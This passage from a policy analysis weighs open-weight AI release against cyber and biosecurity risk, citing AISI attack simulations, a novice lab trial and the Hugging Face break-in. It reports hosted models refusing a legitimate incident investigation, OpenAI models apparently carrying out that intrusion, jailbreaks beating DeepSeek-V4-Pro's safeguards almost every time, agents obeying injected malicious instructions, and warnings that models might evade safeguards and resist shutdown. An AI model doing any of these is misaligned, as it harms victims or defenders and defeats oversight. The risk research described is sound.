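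The Chinese government gave companies another motive. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the October draft would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. It might also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models. A company that publishes weights cannot keep foreigners from downloading them, so weakening a model's offensive abilities may be the easiest way to keep publishing. The draft was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).

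The draft does not fully explain Tencent's decision. Hy4 came out 19 days after the draft, and The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* says the company filtered out material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing during training. Tencent had probably begun that work before the draft appeared, though it may have known about it in advance. Xi Jinping had called for both openness and "controllability" in July, according to Tech Policy Press. Actualno connects DeepSeek's policy with a national safety framework from September, which warned that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being shut down.

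The companies could also see the danger for themselves. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking skills would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". He used to work for OpenAI and may have brought ideas about safety with him, but the reason he gave would apply even if no American company had held anything back. Alibaba may also have a commercial motive, because it can charge for the use of a model that nobody can download.

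The evidence of influence would be stronger if a company named a rival's restraint as its reason, or if open-weight developers not subject to Chinese rules made a similar change. Whatever their causes, these decisions contradict the assumption that Chinese developers will publish everything they build no matter what others do. If they keep holding back offensive abilities, open models could fall further behind in hacking, and withholding a closed model would gain more time than the 2026 measurements suggest. But GLM-5.3 and the other capable models already published will remain available. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from the training of newer models is a good compromise, but that no existing method can eliminate the risk.

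## Does open access help attackers more than defenders?

Withholding a model protects hospitals only if attackers would gain more from it than hospitals would. If hospitals could use the weights to repair their systems faster than criminals could break in, delaying release would leave hospitals worse off. Supporters and critics of open release disagree about which outcome is more likely. Each side also tends to compare open release with a different alternative, as these invented figures illustrate.

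| Who has a capable model | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| Attackers only | 40 |
| Everyone | 20 |
| Vetted defenders only | 5 |

A supporter and a critic of open release could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about release, because they differ on whether attackers would get a capable model anyway. The supporter expects that they would, and so concludes that giving it to everyone cuts attacks from 40 to 20. The critic thinks developers can keep most attackers out of a hosted service, and so concludes that publishing the weights raises attacks from 5 to 20. Most published tests measure only what a model can do for an attacker, so there are no real figures for the whole table. Real figures would probably differ between cybersecurity and biosecurity.

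### A simulated attack on a company network

In The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack, a model starts with access to a company's network and has to explore it, move from machine to machine and take complete control. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published after the model's announcement in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

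In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which includes the kind of systems that control industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it.

Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated ones, which had no active defenders and lacked common security tools. A model was also not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks, but could not say how the model would perform against good defences. These were also closed models. The open GLM-5.2 had got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 when AISI tested it on simulated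 networks.

Defences matter a lot in a 32-step attack. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step, independent of the others, and can stop the attack as soon as it does. The attacker then gets through every step unnoticed 19 per cent of the time. If the chance of noticing each step is 10 per cent, that falls to 3 per cent. Andrea Miotti's point that an attacker needs to get lucky only once is therefore less convincing when someone is watching the network. When nobody is watching, the attacker can keep trying, and a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

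Open access would do the most harm to organisations that don't monitor their networks. Many of these are the small organisations that Zuckerberg hopes it will protect. An open model could do some of the monitoring cheaply, but their staff would have to install it and respond to its warnings.

### The defenders at Hugging Face

The best-known case of an open model helping defenders is from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and moved through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and staff then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events.

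Hugging Face first sent the records to leading hosted models. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it contained, on the company's systems.

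Hugging Face did not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names Claude Opus and Fable, while The Indian Express says the model was "likely" Claude Fable 5. Hugging Face also did not know at first that its attackers were OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) announced this five days after the disclosure, which meant that an open model had helped the victim of an attack by closed models.

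This is good evidence that defenders need some open models, but it doesn't show that they need the strongest ones. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models at hacking but was still good enough to analyse the records. A release threshold could allow models like it while holding back more dangerous ones. Providers could also exempt vetted investigators from their filters, although a company under attack can't wait long for approval. Hugging Face advises others to prepare before an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

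In his essay, Zuckerberg cited the case as an example of open models patching vulnerabilities. Hugging Face credited GLM-5.2 with analysing the attack but did not say that the model repaired anything.

An open model can also create risks for the team that uses it. In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) cites a finding that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. An attacker could hide such instructions in files that a defender asks the model to read. Remler also judges that Chinese systems, many of them released with open weights, can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks.

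### The open letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Nvidia published an open letter arguing that broad access helps defenders. The Indian Express credits Jensen Huang with writing it. The letter argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to their attacks, and that many teams with such models can find and fix more flaws. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia adds that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own infrastructure are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most".

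The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it doesn't estimate how much attackers would gain. It assumes they already use advanced AI, which makes almost any help for defenders look worthwhile.

The letter also cites open-source software, where public scrutiny can make a program more secure than secrecy would. The comparison is only partly apt. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can usually point to the faulty lines and publish a fix. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and a tester who finds that a model gives dangerous help cannot remove that ability from the copies attackers hold. The letter's stronger argument is that defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws in other software.

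In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei denied that broad access necessarily favours defenders. The letter had made a weaker claim, that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to AI security. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes the weights of its own models, also regards the net effect as uncertain. It notes that a model good at finding flaws could help defenders patch them first or help attackers exploit large numbers of unpatched systems. It concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is not safe.

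In cybersecurity, a capable model may help defenders more in the long run, but attackers probably have the advantage until most organisations have installed security patches.

### Fast attacks and slow defences in biology

Amodei fears that attackers would keep their advantage for much longer in biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, for which he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. A software company can send a fix to a million computers overnight, but a vaccine maker has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine before patients can receive it, one at a time.

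Open weights may also help defenders less in biology because developers can identify them more easily. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, but only a fairly small number of laboratories, vaccine makers and health agencies would develop the response to a new virus. Developers could vet them and offer them hosted access. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its models. A laboratory in a country that these companies won't serve would still have a good reason to want the weights.

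Amodei's argument depends on models making an attack much easier. Biology also differs from hacking in that a biological attack takes skilled physical work before there is anything to defend against. Scientists can test whether a model helps with that work.

### The trial of 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues came close to running the ideal experiment that Holden Karnofsky described for a weapons threshold. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

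The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only laboratory training was in safety. They used a harmless stand-in to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, so this filtering can't have caused the result.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. In the group with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the group without it, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

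So few people finished that the main comparison is weak. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the data, they therefore pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 (a modest reduction) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

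Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at the cell task, and the AI group became less convinced during the study that the models were helping.

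Ryan Greenblatt's view is that some models of mid-2025 could quite plausibly give amateurs significant help with weapons. The trial makes a very large effect less likely for those models, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project. But participants worked alone and could not study at home, as a determined attacker could. All of them were novices, so the result is a poor guide to how much a model would help a trained biologist.

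### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

Models look far more useful for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons risks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the models' full benefit.

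One explanation for the weaker result in the laboratory is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing experiments. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the virologist Michael Imperiale warns that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. A scientist has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time. If the novices failed because they lacked this skill, improving the written advice might help them only a little.

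A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attributes more of the lack of uplift to the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one core task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method on a computer before joining the pieces by hand.

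| People in the AI group | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Could have succeeded by hand with the choices they made | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate by hand | 21% | 41% |

The original count included people who had asked for the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and many of them then used the wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave bad advice at this stage, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If the 31 people who chose wrongly had chosen well and then succeeded in the laboratory at the same rate as the others, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who could spot a model's mistake may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

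Some of the same organisation's scientists go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives this view limited support. Most participants learned to grow cells, even without AI, but very few finished the whole core sequence.

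Machines might also replace some of the hands-on lab work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology and programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One OpenAI model wrote a procedure for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. A novice would still need access to such a robot, and assembling DNA falls far short of producing a weapon.

Nobody appears to have repeated the novice trial with 2026 models, so evidence about them comes mostly from computer tests and developers. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but such teams are much stronger than the novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) includes extracts from OpenAI's system card, which reports a more reassuring result for GPT-6.2 Astra. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological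 threats from a version without safeguards, and found it weak at combining known concepts into creative or novel ones.

That exercise tested invention, which an attacker copying a known virus wouldn't need. OpenAI also commissioned a simulation to measure how much laboratory work the model could do on its own, but had not yet decided what result would be worrying. A developer can't use such a test in a release threshold until it decides that.

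### Whether safeguards survive publication

A published model keeps only its built-in safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safety, examined those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by sending it harmful requests about unconventional weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request, but when the testers tried to get round its safeguards, they succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in each area.

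The model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. This matters because an attacker gains little from defeating a safeguard if the model then gives worse answers. One of the weaknesses was public before DeepSeek released V4-Pro, so the company could have looked for it.

Struppek and colleagues tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own programming interface and did not alter any weights, so their test shows that the model was poorly protected even as a hosted service. They did not test a closed model for comparison. They measured whether V4-Pro would give detailed harmful answers, but did not check whether a novice could carry them out. The test took place seven months before DeepSeek published its conditions for releasing weights.

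Together with the Hugging Face case, the test suggests that safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect more than they hinder attackers, because an honest investigator asks directly and is refused, while an attacker looks for a way around the refusal. Supporters of openness can conclude that such safeguards aren't worth the trouble, and critics can conclude that developers should treat a published model as if it had no refusal training.

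Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as Tencent did with Hy4, might give more lasting protection than refusal training, but a developer's choice to filter is not evidence that filtering works. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer, but he doesn't claim it has solved the problem.

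Filtering has two limits. An attacker might train the missing material back in, and a filtered model may be able to use that material if someone gives it the relevant documents or a web browser. To test filtering convincingly, researchers would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the dangerous material. They would then compare the models' ordinary abilities, their dangerous abilities and how much effort it would take to restore what the filter had removed. They would need to repeat the comparison with both models using a web browser, as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for biological threats could.

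### Results that would change minds

In cybersecurity, AISI plans to test models on networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Researchers could go further by giving the same open model to both attacker and defender, then comparing the results with a network where neither has it. If fewer attacks succeeded when both sides had the model, supporters of open release would have direct evidence that it helps defenders more than attackers. If more succeeded, supporters would need to show that defenders catch up quickly enough to justify the early harm.

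Critics also need to show that restricted access keeps most attackers out. If attackers could get as much help from the best hosted models as FAR.AI got from DeepSeek's, restricting access would not limit capable models to vetted defenders, and publishing the weights would add less danger than critics suppose. The case for hosted access would be much stronger if filters stopped nearly all determined attackers and still let emergency investigators do their work.

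In biology, the most useful next step is to repeat the novice trial with current models and more people. If about 6.6 per cent of the internet group again finished, the trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Another null result at that size would weaken the case for withholding weights to stop novices, though the effect on trained biologists would have to be tested separately.

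Even a large effect, which would favour the critics, would not translate directly into deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what it would mean if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

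Critics would have much less reason to oppose publishing a filtered model if a skilled team spent months trying to restore its dangerous abilities and failed. If the team succeeded in a few days, supporters would have to defend the release on the assumption that attackers could use all of the unfiltered model's abilities.
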